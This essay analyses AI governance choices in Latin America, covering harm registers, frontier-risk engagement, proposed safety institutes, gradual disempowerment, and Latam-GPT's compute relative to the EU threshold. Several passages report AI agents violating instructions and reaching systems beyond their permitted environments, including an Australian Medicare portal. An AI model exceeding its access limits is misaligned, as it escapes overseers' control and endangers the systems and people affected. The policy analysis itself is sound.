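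Venturini and Meira object that people often present AI risk through "futuristic science-fiction-like scenarios" although researchers have already documented harms such as gender-based violence and abusive policing. They propose a permanent international mechanism for recording harms. Journalists, trade unions and community groups would supply evidence in a shared format, and UN bodies would have to take it into account. They want this evidence to reach governments before scientists agree on it, because the affected communities are usually the ones who identify such harms. They also call for a ban or moratorium on systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

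### The argument step by step

None of these organisations sets out its reasoning as a formal argument, but their texts support one with four premises:

1. The harms of AI already fall unequally.
2. Capability and most of the benefit lie abroad.
3. Governments have few people who can regulate AI.
4. Those people should work where harm is present and the state can act.

It follows that governments in the region should deal with development and inclusion first.

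Globethics and its partners support the claim about unequal harm by pointing to the workers who label data and moderate content for AI companies, often in precarious conditions and without psychological support, and to data centres in areas already short of water. The region bears these harms while companies elsewhere collect most of the revenue. The paper also cites figures from Sumsub, which reports that identity fraud in the region grew by 137% in 2024 and deepfake incidents by 255% between 2023 and 2024. Sumsub sells identity checks, so it has an interest in alarming numbers, and growth rates are hard to interpret without the initial number of cases. The figures also don't show who the victims were. The United Nations panel observes that most evidence on AI's impacts comes from rich, English-speaking settings. The claim about unequal harm is therefore plausible, but its supporters have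 few regional measurements, which is a good reason to create the register that Venturini and Meira propose.

The evidence on concentration is much stronger. Latin America and the Caribbean have about 8% of the world's people but receive 1.12% of global investment in AI, according to the 2025 Latin American AI index, which Globethics cites. The United Nations panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. That left 10% for all other countries, so the region's share must be small. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models that year, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The Group of 77 fears that developing countries will remain "mere consumers". Escambray's *Grupo de los 77 más China deciden posturas en Nueva York* reported that Uruguay's foreign minister, Mario Lubetkin,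 repeated the warning in September.

The shortage of regulators is evident even in diplomacy. In April, G77 negotiators asked the co-chairs of the Dialogue not to hold sessions at the same time, because many delegations are too small to attend two at once. Capacity also varies greatly within the region. In an index by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US research group, Uruguay scores 10 points, Brazil, Chile and Peru 8, the Dominican Republic 5 and Venezuela 3. The index rates countries on AI policy and democratic values and does not count technical staff, so it is only a rough guide to what a regulator can do. The United Nations panel finds that most governments in advanced economies also lack the staff to keep up.

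The case depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is a judgement about priorities. Facial recognition is a good example in its favour. The same index raises concerns about its use in Argentina, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic. A government that uses facial recognition can limit it or switch it off without asking a foreign company or parliament, but it has no such power over the training of a frontier model in California. Work on local institutions also determines whether AI brings any benefit. The UN panel describes a programme in India that used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The programme saved thousands of people at risk from going blind because a care network was already in place to treat them.

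But a government could send scarce staff wherever they would prevent the most expected harm, rather than "where harm is present and the state can act." The two rules lead to the same assignments if catastrophes are unlikely or if small states can do nothing about them. Otherwise, a government could accept the first three premises and still assign some of its best people to frontier risk.

### Objections and replies

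The harms AI causes today do not show that its future harms will be small. The United Nations panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The register of harms that Venturini and Meira propose would have this weakness because it could not include harms that have not yet happened.

People who put development first can accept all of this. Their argument is about where a small regulator does the most good, and it would hold even if frontier risk were large, provided that a ministry in Quito or Tegucigalpa could do little to reduce it. This is a good reply to proposals that need a lot of money or staff, such as a national laboratory that tests whether models can help to make weapons, but a poor one to proposals that need little of either, such as adding a sentence on frontier testing to a ministerial declaration. Whether attention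 to safety crowds out inclusion in practice is a separate, empirical question. Some frontier risks are also becoming present harms. The UN panel reports that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks and that evidence is accumulating of AI agents violating their instructions. A government that deals only with present harms will therefore still have to deal with some frontier risks later.

Another objection follows from the inclusion argument itself. If AI's everyday harms fall hardest on poor countries, catastrophes may too. The UN panel considers the Global South "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks" because it has fewer means to resist and recover. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, listed both kinds of harm together at the UN in September. He warned that badly governed AI could "deepen inequality, expose critical systems, displace workers" and leave developing countries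 dependent on others, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*.

The best answer is that development builds resilience. A country with well-funded hospitals, trained security staff and backup systems recovers faster from an attack, whatever model the attacker used. This argument is persuasive for fraud and most cyberattacks, but less so for an engineered epidemic, which good hospitals could contain but not prevent, or for loss of control, where much depends on what the developer did before release. If resilience is the aim, supporters of this argument should also want some of the money for inclusion spent on security staff and backup systems, but the Group of 77 mentions neither in its four requests.

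The last objection is that a country can build capacity and still depend on foreign suppliers. A ministry with well-trained staff but no means of testing a model must, like the hospital in Asunción, take the supplier's word that the model is safe. Even governments with more expertise are in a similar position, since the United Nations panel finds that their experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

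Civil society and the South Centre can answer this objection. Globethics and its partners want audit laboratories whose results countries in the region would recognise, so that verification no longer depends on developers' own assessments. The South Centre wants developing countries to have institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify" AI systems. The objection is stronger against the Group of 77. In Geneva it asked for stronger regulators but said nothing about testing, and in May it treated weak capacity as a reason to be wary of common standards.

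Testing would matter even more if countries followed the South Centre's advice and promoted open-source models. With an open model, sensitive data can stay in the country and the supplier can't cut off access. But other people can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't see how they use it or intervene. A government that adopted open models to avoid depending on a supplier would therefore have to do some of the safety work itself and would need laboratories for it.

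## The case for engaging with frontier risk

Some researchers want Latin American governments to address catastrophic AI risk directly, even though no company in the region builds frontier models. Some recommend joining the institutions that already study these risks, others redefining safety around the risks the region itself faces, and others building the capacity to test models domestically. Each proposal also attracts people who care mainly about present harms, and some of its best-known supporters hardly mention catastrophe.

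### Harm in countries without frontier laboratories

Latin American governments have a reason to engage with frontier risk because a model can harm a country that had no part in making it. People there may use the model, and an attacker can use it from anywhere. Resilient hospitals and banks limit the damage, but to change what a developer does before release, a government has to influence the developer or the state where it is based.

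In 2022, before AI agents could carry out such attacks, foreign ransomware gangs crippled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency. Frontier models could make attacks like this cheaper. In the 2025 Brookings webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made this argument about Southeast Asia, where criminal networks run large scam centres. He wanted people who test models for cyber risk to study how local criminals operate. Police and bank investigators in São Paulo or Bogotá have this knowledge and could share it without a laboratory.

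In 2026, AI agents reached computer systems outside the environments their operators meant them to stay in. One was a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Like Latin America, Australia has no frontier laboratory, so the incident supports the main premise of the exposure argument. It is much weaker support for the more alarming conclusions, because an agent exceeding its limits shows that containment can fail, but that alone is not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it.

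None of the systems the agents reached is confirmed to be Latin American. This is only mildly reassuring, because a ministry might find out about such an intrusion only if the developer reported it, and its own security staff could easily mistake an agent for a human intruder. No government in the region has a working AI safety institute that could ask developers whether their agents reached systems there.

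Experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely at all, but that uncertainty is no reason to ignore the risk. If a catastrophe would cost the region $100 billion and had a 1% chance of happening within ten years (both figures are hypothetical), the expected loss would be $1 billion. A policy that reduced the chance by a tenth would be worth up to $100 million, but one that reduced it by a thousandth would be worth only $1 million. The value of a policy therefore depends heavily on how much a Latin American government could reduce the risk. A few measures are useful however likely a catastrophe is. For example, an office that receives incident reports from developers would also help with ordinary data breaches.

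### Joining the institutions that exist

Maia Levy Daniel, a researcher at the University of San Andrés in Argentina, makes the fullest case for joining in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* (2025). She expects most of the national bills to fail. She also finds their safety requirements generic and inconsistent with one another, except in Brazil's bill, which legislators and others discussed for three years. Countries could improve on this by agreeing at regional meetings on what safety means and which steps it requires. International bodies are still settling the basic concepts and standards, and their choices will affect Latin America whether or not it takes part. She therefore wants the regional initiatives to have a place in the summits and in the network of safety institutes. Since few governments can afford their own institute, she suggests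 regional ones.

Her argument about timing is persuasive. Changing a standard is easier while people are still drafting it, and a delegation costs far less than a laboratory. Kraprayoon similarly said in the Brookings webinar that he did not think a country should need a highly technical research facility before joining the global discussion. He described plans in Southeast Asia for a shared safety network with a regional secretariat.

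The obvious objection to engaging is that Latin American countries mostly buy AI and have little say over computing power, access to models or the terms on which companies release them. Joining negotiations doesn't change that. Grace Chege, who works on AI safety in Africa with the ILINA Program, offered a partial answer at the same event. She suggested that African researchers develop expertise that others lack, for instance in neglected areas of model evaluation, so that their governments have something to offer in negotiations. Latin America could build similar expertise in its languages and local crime. This would give it influence over how others test models, but probably not over whether a company trains a dangerous one.

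Membership also offers only limited protection. In 2025 CEBRI, the Brazilian Center for International Relations, republished a list of the network's ten members, which includes Kenya and Australia but no Latin American country. Australia's membership did not keep an AI agent away from its Medicare portal. A member can learn from other institutes' tests and help set common methods, but membership gives it no power to stop a release.

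Levy Daniel acknowledges another weakness, political turnover. A new administration can disregard what the last one signed, and the regional agreements have no enforcement mechanism. She pointed out in February 2025 that Brazil seemed to favour regulation while Argentina's government was discouraging it to attract investors. Nine months later, Argentina rejected the AI paragraph at Santa Marta. A regional institute that relied on annual contributions from such governments would have an unstable budget.

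The regional risks she describes are also well short of catastrophic, such as misleading answers in Spanish and the use of personal data to train models in countries with weaker privacy laws than Europe's. She wants human rights impact assessments and would prefer a rights-based approach to Europe's risk-based one. Her article is good evidence that some Latin American experts want a place in safety institutions, but not that they would use it to press for rules on frontier models.

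### Giving safety a regional meaning

At the Brookings webinar, Levy Daniel said that AI safety has no clear definition in Latin America and that Spanish has no perfect translation for it. In the region's policy documents, she said, the term usually refers to requirements for AI systems and duties for the people responsible for them, intended to minimise harm and protect human rights. The discussion centres on bias, fairness, transparency, privacy and human oversight, with little about what governments should ask companies to do.

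Craig Ramlal, a lecturer at the University of the West Indies in Trinidad who served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, proposed a much broader meaning for the Caribbean. He listed several dangers that safety frameworks from elsewhere tend to neglect:

- models that misrepresent Creole and Indigenous languages and cultures
- dependence on foreign systems, and the loss of control over local data
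- automation of jobs in tourism and call centres
- power cuts, unstable internet connections and natural disasters that interrupt AI services

Ramlal also wants countries to have "digital compute security", meaning reliable access to computing power, on the model of energy security. Kraprayoon doubted that every country should build its own computing capacity. Chips improve so quickly that a data centre may be out of date when it opens, and he wondered whether AI might be more like a vaccine, which a few countries develop and many can use. Ramlal replied that governments would not want another country to process their sensitive data. Their disagreement is about access, so it would remain even if nobody worried about catastrophic risk.

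A broad definition like Ramlal's makes it easier for governments in the region to see safety as their own concern. But it could also let them publish a safety strategy that covers jobs, language and electricity supply but not whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. How useful the broader definition is for this debate depends on whether governments add local risks to the existing list of dangers or replace the list with them.

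A Brazilian version of the idea keeps catastrophic risk at the centre. It takes its name from *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, the programme of Oswald de Andrade and other modernists of the 1920s, who wanted to absorb European art and make something Brazilian from it rather than copy or reject it. In AI safety, this means taking a foreign method such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and adapting it to the region's languages, criminals and public health systems. Supporters prefer this to sending talented people to work in foreign laboratories, or to building separate regional models in the hope that ownership will bring influence. They complain that legislators have instead copied Europe's rules on the uses of AI and left out most of its rules on the most capable models.

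This research is a more practical way to gain leverage than appealing for representation, because foreign developers need some of the results. If a safeguard fails in Portuguese, criminals elsewhere can use Portuguese to get around it. A public health database with poor security could expose data that help an attacker in another country. The approach works best for misuse, where language and local knowledge matter. It is less useful for finding out whether a model has hidden goals, because those come from its training and researchers need access to the model to look for them.

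### Gradual disempowerment and economic dependency

Some supporters of the Brazilian approach also argue that fear of losing control to AI and fear of foreign dependency are at bottom the same fear. They rely on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how humanity could lose control without any sudden takeover. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.
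2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles.
3. Firms and governments that use the substitute gain an advantage, so the others come under pressure to follow.
4. People lose the influence that came with being needed. A strike does little to a firm without workers, and a government that draws its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters.
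5. Losses in one area weaken people in the others. Companies that grow rich from automation can shape both politics and culture, which makes it harder for citizens to use the state to restrain them.
6. Eventually people may be unable to reverse the process, even though every step was a reasonable choice and no AI system rebelled.

Dependency theory grew out of the work of the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch at ECLAC from the late 1940s. Prebisch divided the world economy into an industrial centre and a periphery that exported raw materials, and argued that the prices of those exports tended to fall relative to the prices of the manufactured goods the periphery had to import. Later writers, including the Brazilian sociologist Fernando Henrique Cardoso, studied how foreign interests and local elites together limited a peripheral country's choices.

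Dependency theory and the account by Kulveit and colleagues describe similar early stages. A tax agency might rent a foreign AI system to check returns because it is cheaper than hiring inspectors. If the experienced inspectors then retired and nobody trained new ones, ten years later the agency would be unable to do without the system and would have to accept whatever price and conditions the supplier set. A dependency theorist and a reader of Kulveit and colleagues would both recognise what had happened and say that the agency should have kept some of its inspectors.

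They would disagree about the remedy. If the agency switched to an equally capable Brazilian system, the dependency theorist would be largely satisfied. But the inspectors would still be gone, and the country's people would have no more influence over the state than before. A national model can end dependence on a foreign supplier while speeding up disempowerment.

Gradual disempowerment also differs from dependency in why people are weak. The centre wanted the periphery's minerals, crops, labour and markets, which gave peripheral countries something to withhold. Venezuela helped to found OPEC on that basis. In gradual disempowerment, people are weak because nobody needs what they have to offer. Dependency also transfers power from some people to others, whereas in the final stage that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people in the rich countries have lost power too.

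Dependence and disempowerment are separate processes that can make each other worse. Dependent countries might feel disempowerment first, since the profits from automated work would go abroad, where their governments could not easily tax them. This gives people who worry about sovereignty a good reason to read the safety literature, but it doesn't show that they already agree with it.

The disempowerment argument is uncertain because it assumes that AI can replace people in most of the roles that give them influence, and that institutions stop serving people they no longer need. States that live on oil revenue are an imperfect test of the second assumption. Some became unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, did not. If strong institutions can protect people, building them serves the development agenda and also reduces the risk of disempowerment.

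### Testing models at home

Brazil has the most detailed proposal for local capacity. In *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* (2025), the technology policy institute ITS Rio worked with CEBRI to design a body that would do research, issue technical guidelines and promote cooperation. Specialists would lead it, and people from government, business, universities and civil society would help govern it. It would advise but have no power to regulate. To save money, it would adapt other institutes' testing methods where possible.

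The proposal has no budget. After consulting other experts, ITS Rio listed public, private and mixed funding as options and suggested that the institute could build on an existing body such as Inmetro, Brazil's national metrology institute. It left open whether the new institute should be independent or part of the state. An independent institute would be harder for one government or company to capture, but officials would find it difficult to take part formally, and the institute might struggle to represent Brazil in a network of government bodies.

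The institute has "Opportunities" in its name because ITS Rio presents it as part of a second wave that would promote the use of AI as well as study its dangers. ITS Rio also describes a growing concern that talk of existential threats overstates the risks. Supporters made the same case at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, where IGF's *AI Safety Institutes 2.0* (2025) described a model that goes beyond a "risk-centered approach". Yet ITS Rio's report also records a preference in the consultations for limiting the institute to safety and risk, in the form of red lines. Its examples, mass surveillance and social scoring, concern uses of AI. The institute could evaluate frontier models, which is among the research tasks ITS Rio borrows from existing institutes, but the design would not require it.

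Microsoft paid for part of the report, and its interests fit an institute that promotes adoption and can't issue fines, but this doesn't discredit the design. ITS Rio found that the first safety institutes generally had no regulatory powers either, and developers may share more information with an adviser than with a body that can punish them.

On 20 August 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced a National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI as part of a 2.3 billion real package. The centre will analyse the risks and failures of AI models on the market, according to Exame's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,3 bilhões para infraestrutura de IA e supercomputador* (2026). TNOnline's *Governo lança plano de IA que inclui supercomputadores* reported that the Federal University of Minas Gerais will host it, with about 50 million reais over two years. An official table from April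 2025 on gov.br gives a lower figure, apparently 40 million, to be paid from the national science fund. ITS Rio knew of the plan in 2025 and listed the centre among the bodies whose work its own institute might duplicate.

The centre would get about 2% of the package. Its 25 million reais a year, or $5 million at five reais to the dollar, is enough for a serious research group. Singapore's safety institute gets roughly $7.5 million a year, according to the list that CEBRI republished. The bigger limitation is that the centre would examine models already "on the market". It could then warn hospitals and ministries about a flaw, but it would be too late to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. TNOnline also describes the centre's purpose as research and advice on safety standards, so it appears to have no power to compel developers to cooperate. Lula was running for re-election when he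 announced the centre, so Levy Daniel's warning about changes of government applies here too.

Brazil's presidency had also proposed a legal basis for this kind of work in 2025. The Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB) reproduces the draft in *Indicacao no 121 2025 Mensagem 1.845 da Presidencia da Republica* (2026). Article 3 would let federal bodies support infrastructure for evaluating the "segurança", transparency and other aspects of AI applications and models. Because it covers models, the state could fund tests of a model itself and not just of its uses. But the article only permits such support, and "segurança" can mean either safety or security, so it is unclear whether officials would test for dangerous capabilities or for security flaws such as weak passwords.

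Smaller countries would need to share expertise. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025) recommends national safety units, national or regional safety institutes, and a regional governance network modelled on the Pan American Health Organization. That organization is a useful model because its members pool expertise that few of them could maintain alone. But the proposed units and institutes would oversee "high-risk systems", which in most bills means systems for uses such as credit or health care, so the institutes would still need a separate mandate for frontier models.

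### The people who would do the work

Any such institute would need staff, and the region already trains a few people in AI safety. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo co-founded, has a couple of hundred members around the University of Buenos Aires and is probably the largest AI safety community in Latin America. It runs courses, weekly workshops where members reproduce recent safety papers in code, and a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend.

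Its members work on problems central to the international field. Some study whether people can detect a model's bad behaviour by reading its written reasoning. Others study debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can assess their claims. They have also built tools to improve tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do much of this at weekend hackathons and workshops, without the computing power or steady salaries of a permanent laboratory.

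The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales approaches the subject through public policy. It is based in Spain but studies Latin America, and its Spanish-language work on global catastrophic risks is useful to officials who don't read the English literature. But it can't substitute for an institution that answers to a Latin American government.

The field is fragile. Two of its best-known training programmes have closed: Condor Camp, which Brazilians founded, and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. No university in the region has a permanent laboratory for technical AI safety. As a result, many of the people who do well in these programmes leave for institutions in the United States or Europe. They may do more there to reduce the global risk than they could at home, but a ministry in Buenos Aires or Lima can't call on them as easily.

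Most of the money for AI safety research in the region comes from US-based philanthropy with ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. Local institutions are understandably wary of seeming to carry out someone else's agenda. The source of the money can influence which risks researchers study, though it doesn't change how serious those risks are. Several programmes could also close at once if one funder changed its strategy. National science councils such as Argentina's CONICET and Brazil's CNPq already pay for AI research. If they set aside part of that funding for safety, local scientists would choose the projects, and the Buenos Aires group could begin studies that take longer than a weekend.

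## The cases against outside rules: sovereignty and light regulation

A Latin American government can object to model-level rules for two different reasons. The sovereignty objection is that the countries ahead in AI will write the rules and use them to stay ahead. The light-regulation objection is that strict rules deter investors, whoever writes them. Brazil's government is the region's main advocate of the first objection, and Argentina's is the main advocate of the second.

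### What the BRICS leaders agreed in Rio

BRICS is a bloc of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its leaders signed a separate statement on AI at their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025, according to D'Auria's article on Brazil's BRICS website, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. Brazil is the bloc's only full member from Latin America. Bolivia and Cuba, which are partner countries, also endorsed the text, D'Auria reported. The bloc's foreign ministers reaffirmed it that September in a media statement (BRICS, 2025).

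The BRICS leaders limited their guidelines to non-military AI. They put the United Nations at the core of AI governance, allow regional and multi-stakeholder bodies a complementary role, and want governments to avoid "fragmentation and duplication" of effort "at all costs". The AI safety summits and the network of safety institutes are both outside the UN, and few developing countries belong to the network, but the leaders don't name either. The leaders also want countries to agree on standards by consensus. If the UN required consensus for a binding rule on models, any large AI power could block it.

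The leaders encourage "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models", meaning general-purpose models that others can download and adapt. They expect openness to spread skills and to let outsiders audit AI systems. They limit this support to what is "in line with national policies and priorities", so a government could restrict the release of a dangerous model without clearly breaking with the text. The leaders do not discuss what should happen when an open model has dangerous capabilities.

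The leaders briefly discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. They call for a "prudent approach", with ethical research and responsible deployment, and hope that AGI will speed up economic growth in developing countries. They warn that if only a few actors had AGI, it could worsen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence". They do not mention loss of control, although elsewhere they want humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight" and governments to address long-term risks as well as immediate ones.

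Two other sentences are relevant to model-level rules, one supporting them and the other counting against them. The leaders want AI systems "carefully designed" so that people can detect and prevent misuse, such as fraud and computer attacks. Design is largely the developer's job, so a diplomat could cite this sentence in favour of duties on developers. But the leaders also raise the sovereignty objection in its most concrete form, warning that technical standards could become "barriers to market entry" that keep out small firms and poorer countries.

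The statement is hard to read simply as a protest by latecomers, because China, a BRICS member, is one of the two leading AI powers. Chinese companies also publish some of the most widely used open models. The statement favours open models and the UN, and leaves each country free to regulate within its own borders, which suits China as well as Brazil.

### Brazil and the Global South coalitions

At the Rio summit, Lula said that AI must not become "the exclusive privilege of a handful of nations" or a tool of manipulation in billionaires' hands, according to a radio bulletin from BRICS Brasil. When he opened the UN General Assembly's debate on 22 September 2026, he told other leaders that the choice was "soberania ou subordinação" (sovereignty or subordination), according to Veja's *Leia a íntegra do discurso do presidente Lula*. Último Segundo's *Lula na ONU* (2026) reported that he also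 said Brazil does not fit in anyone's backyard. Both UN remarks were about world politics in general. They show that Brazil's position on AI is part of a much older foreign policy, but they don't show whether Brazil would accept a particular rule on frontier models.

Benedikter, in *The Ethics of AI in Latin America*, calls this policy "active non-alignment", in which a government joins neither bloc and takes what it can use from each. On that account, Brazil's resistance to a rule would depend partly on who proposed it. Brazil might accept a testing requirement negotiated at the UN but refuse the same requirement if Washington made it a condition for buying chips. The US government has offered allies a complete package of chips, cloud services, models and guardrails, and urged them to adopt American standards. LatinAmerican Post, citing interviews in another magazine, reports that Latin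 American officials compared the offer to a "digital Monroe Doctrine".

Civil-society groups make a more radical case. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of 45 organisations, and the Global South Alliance, a network of 26, issued a joint statement before the Global Dialogue in July 2026. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) summarises it. The coalitions believe that AI has consolidated "neocolonial structures of development", and they blame Chinese companies as well as American ones. They want:

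- AI development that follows the precautionary principle
- "common but differentiated responsibilities", an idea from climate negotiations that gives richer countries heavier duties
- a global moratorium on AI that puts human rights at high risk, such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons
- data rules that respect each country's right to develop
- a "CERN for AI", a shared public computing facility modelled on the European physics laboratory

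These groups want more binding international law, including a UN treaty on transnational corporations. Their moratorium covers uses of AI, as do the red lines in the position paper that Globethics coordinated. But the precautionary principle allows governments to act before they have proof of harm, which is also the usual reason for testing a frontier model before release. Differentiated responsibility also fits well with a compute threshold, which puts duties only on the few companies that can afford very large training runs.

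A rule that falls hardest on the leaders in AI is unlikely to preserve their lead, which weakens the sovereignty objection. The best-known threshold also comes from the European Union, which trails the United States and China in frontier AI. The objection is much stronger against limits on access. A laboratory in Santiago loses little if a foreign law requires Meta to test a model, but it may lose the model its work depends on if the law forbids Meta to publish it.

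### Latam-GPT and the threshold

Latam-GPT is the region's best-known attempt to build its own model. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinates the project, and about 60 institutions from 15 countries have contributed, according to Exame's *Nheengatu ou Bororo* (2026). At its launch in February 2026, Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, called it "strategic and urgent" for Latin America to take part in developing AI (Deslandes, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

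CENIA started from Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had published for others to adapt, and trained it further on about 297 billion tokens of regional text, according to the model card (the developer's description) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The usual rule of thumb gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.97 × 10^11), or about 1.25 × 10^23 operations, roughly an eightieth of Europe's 10^25 threshold. Florez (2026), in *Latam GPT*, a presentation by the project's head of pre-training, rounds the text to 300 billion tokens and gets practically the same result.

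A strict regulator might add the computation Meta had already used to train the base model. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists more than 15 trillion training tokens for that model. The table uses 15 trillion and also shows a scenario Florez considered, in which CENIA would have trained a model of the same size from scratch.

| Training counted | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10^25 |
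|---|---|---|---|---|
| CENIA's training of Latam-GPT | 70 billion | 297 billion | 1.25 × 10^23 | 1.2% |
| Same size, from scratch | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B plus CENIA's training | 70 billion | 15.3 trillion | 6.4 × 10^24 | 64% |

So the fear that this threshold would block regional models is wrong for Latam-GPT, even on the least favourable count. A model that crossed the threshold would also have to meet certain duties but would not be banned.

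The margin may shrink, though. Florez estimated the computing cost of the from-scratch version at $1.2 million. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million. His figure is optimistic because his timetable assumes that every chip runs at about the top speed Nvidia advertises. But even several times that sum would be a small part of the 2.3 billion reais in Lula's AI package. Brazil and Chile have also agreed to train the second version of Latam-GPT together, and Brazil has 87.7% of the 17,330 graphics processors in the regional clusters covered by the latest Latin American AI index, according to La Tercera's *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* (2026). A fixed threshold could one day apply to a Brazilian model far behind the frontier, unless legislators raised the threshold as frontier models grew.

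### If the base model were out of reach

The indirect effect of foreign rules is a better reason to worry. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing new open models, CENIA would still have its copy of Llama 3.1, so the first Latam-GPT would keep working. But later versions would need a newer base model.

*Local Knowledge at a Price* (vgaraujov, 2026) shows how much the base model matters. It compared Latam-GPT with the original Llama and two newer open models less than half their size, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B. On a Spanish-language reasoning test, Latam-GPT scored 45.8%, Llama 61.5%, Qwen 77.8% and Gemma 82.9%. Latam-GPT came first only on CHOCLO, a set of questions about Latin American culture that CENIA's own project produced, with 39.5% against 37.6% for Llama and about 31% for Gemma. The regional training therefore added a little local knowledge but considerably reduced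 general ability. The two-point lead over Llama is also less certain than the loss on the reasoning test, because a single AI model judged the CHOCLO answers.

How much a restriction would hurt depends on its scope. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 31 billion parameters would reach 10^25 operations only after training on about 54 trillion tokens, more than three times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. A limit on publishing models above that threshold would probably still allow the release of base models this size, which already outperform the one CENIA chose. A ban on all open models would leave the region to use old base models or pay to train its own from scratch.

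The same author suggests a way to reduce the exposure. The regional text collection will stay useful after the model is obsolete, and developers could add it to any open model or let a model search it when answering. Losing one supplier would then matter less, though the region would still need some model.

Latam-GPT already depends on American companies in ways unrelated to safety rules. It is subject to Meta's licence, and CENIA trained it on Amazon's cloud. Eugenio Herrera-Berg, one of CENIA's engineers, acknowledged that this contradicts the aim of technological sovereignty and hopes to do without Amazon in future versions, according to NPLA's *Lohnt sich der Traum von einer lateinamerikanischen KI?* (2026). The model now runs on Microsoft's cloud. CNN Chile's *Microsoft se suma a Latam GPT con US$ 250.000 en créditos* (2026) reported that Microsoft is contributing $250,000 in credits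 that expire in February 2027, which could interrupt the service long before a compute threshold would.

### The argument for light rules

People who want light regulation argue that investors can choose among many countries, that most Latin American markets are small, and that compliance costs burden a start-up more than Google. They warn that a country that regulates before it has an AI industry may never get one, so it should let companies build first and deal with harms as they appear.

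Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, accepts part of this argument. In *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2025), a technical note that the Inter-American Development Bank published without adopting its opinions, he warns that costly or unstable rules "risk driving activity elsewhere". But he also calls regulation "innovation's foundation". In his view, clear rules help small firms know what they may do, reassure a public that has little trust in its institutions, restrain dominant companies and help exporters meet foreign standards.

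He also weighs regulating the technology against regulating its outcomes, a choice close to the distinction between model-level and deployment-level rules. Regulating the technology gives governments early control, but the rules can become rigid and out of date. Rules on outcomes keep attention on social effects but may leave critical risks unaddressed until someone is harmed. He wants strict, binding rules for uses such as weapons and biometric surveillance, and suggests that voluntary standards may suit general-purpose applications better. A government could quote him against a binding rule on frontier models, but it would have to ignore his favourable mention of Britain's approach, which includes a safety institute.

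Levy Yeyati's strongest argument for caution is that the region's governments have little capacity to monitor compliance. On an index of digital government, the region's countries score 9% for monitoring, compared with 44% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. If a ministry cannot monitor compliance, its rules will burden the firms that obey them, while violations go undetected. He proposes regulating in stages. Countries could begin with registers of AI systems, clauses in public contracts and basic incident reports, then add certification and specialised evaluation units once they have the staff.

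The evidence is thin both for the prediction that regulation will drive investors away and for the claim that it attracts them. In Americas Quarterly's *Regulating AI on Latin America’s Terms*, Levy Yeyati argues that countries with clear frameworks tend to attract more investment, citing Estonia's digital government and Britain's financial technology. Both countries had other attractions, and he doesn't compare them with similar countries that regulated less. In the Bank's note, he cites a report on technical standards and an OECD policy study for his claim that entrepreneurs value stability "above all", but presents no investment data of his own.

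The investment argument also applies much more to deployment-level rules than to a duty on developers to test their models. Deployment-level rules put costs on local organisations, like the hospital and the software firm in Asunción, whereas the developer abroad would pay for testing. A testing duty would affect the Paraguayan firm only if the developer raised its prices or held back a model. A country that hopes to host frontier training has more to lose from a testing duty, because it would apply to companies the country wants to attract.

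### Conviction or alignment with Washington

Argentina, Paraguay and El Salvador are the Latin American governments most closely associated with light AI regulation. Since President Donald Trump revoked earlier US safety guidance in early 2025, governments that believe in light regulation and governments that want to please Washington have usually taken the same positions. Cases where these motives would have led to different behaviour are therefore the most useful for telling them apart.

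The dates suggest that Argentina opposes AI regulation more from conviction than to align itself with the United States. Milei was already promoting the country to Silicon Valley as a lightly regulated home for AI in May 2024, when Joe Biden's administration still required developers of the largest models to report safety tests, so Argentina did not copy its policy from Trump's. Argentina also rejected the Santa Marta paragraph but accepted the less demanding one from Bogotá, which is consistent with a real objection to regulatory duties. But Milei has sought close ties with the United States since he took office in December 2023, and he turned down an invitation to join BRICS that same month. Either motive could explain his refusal in November 2026 to join the Declaration of Madrid, which includes language on digital sovereignty.

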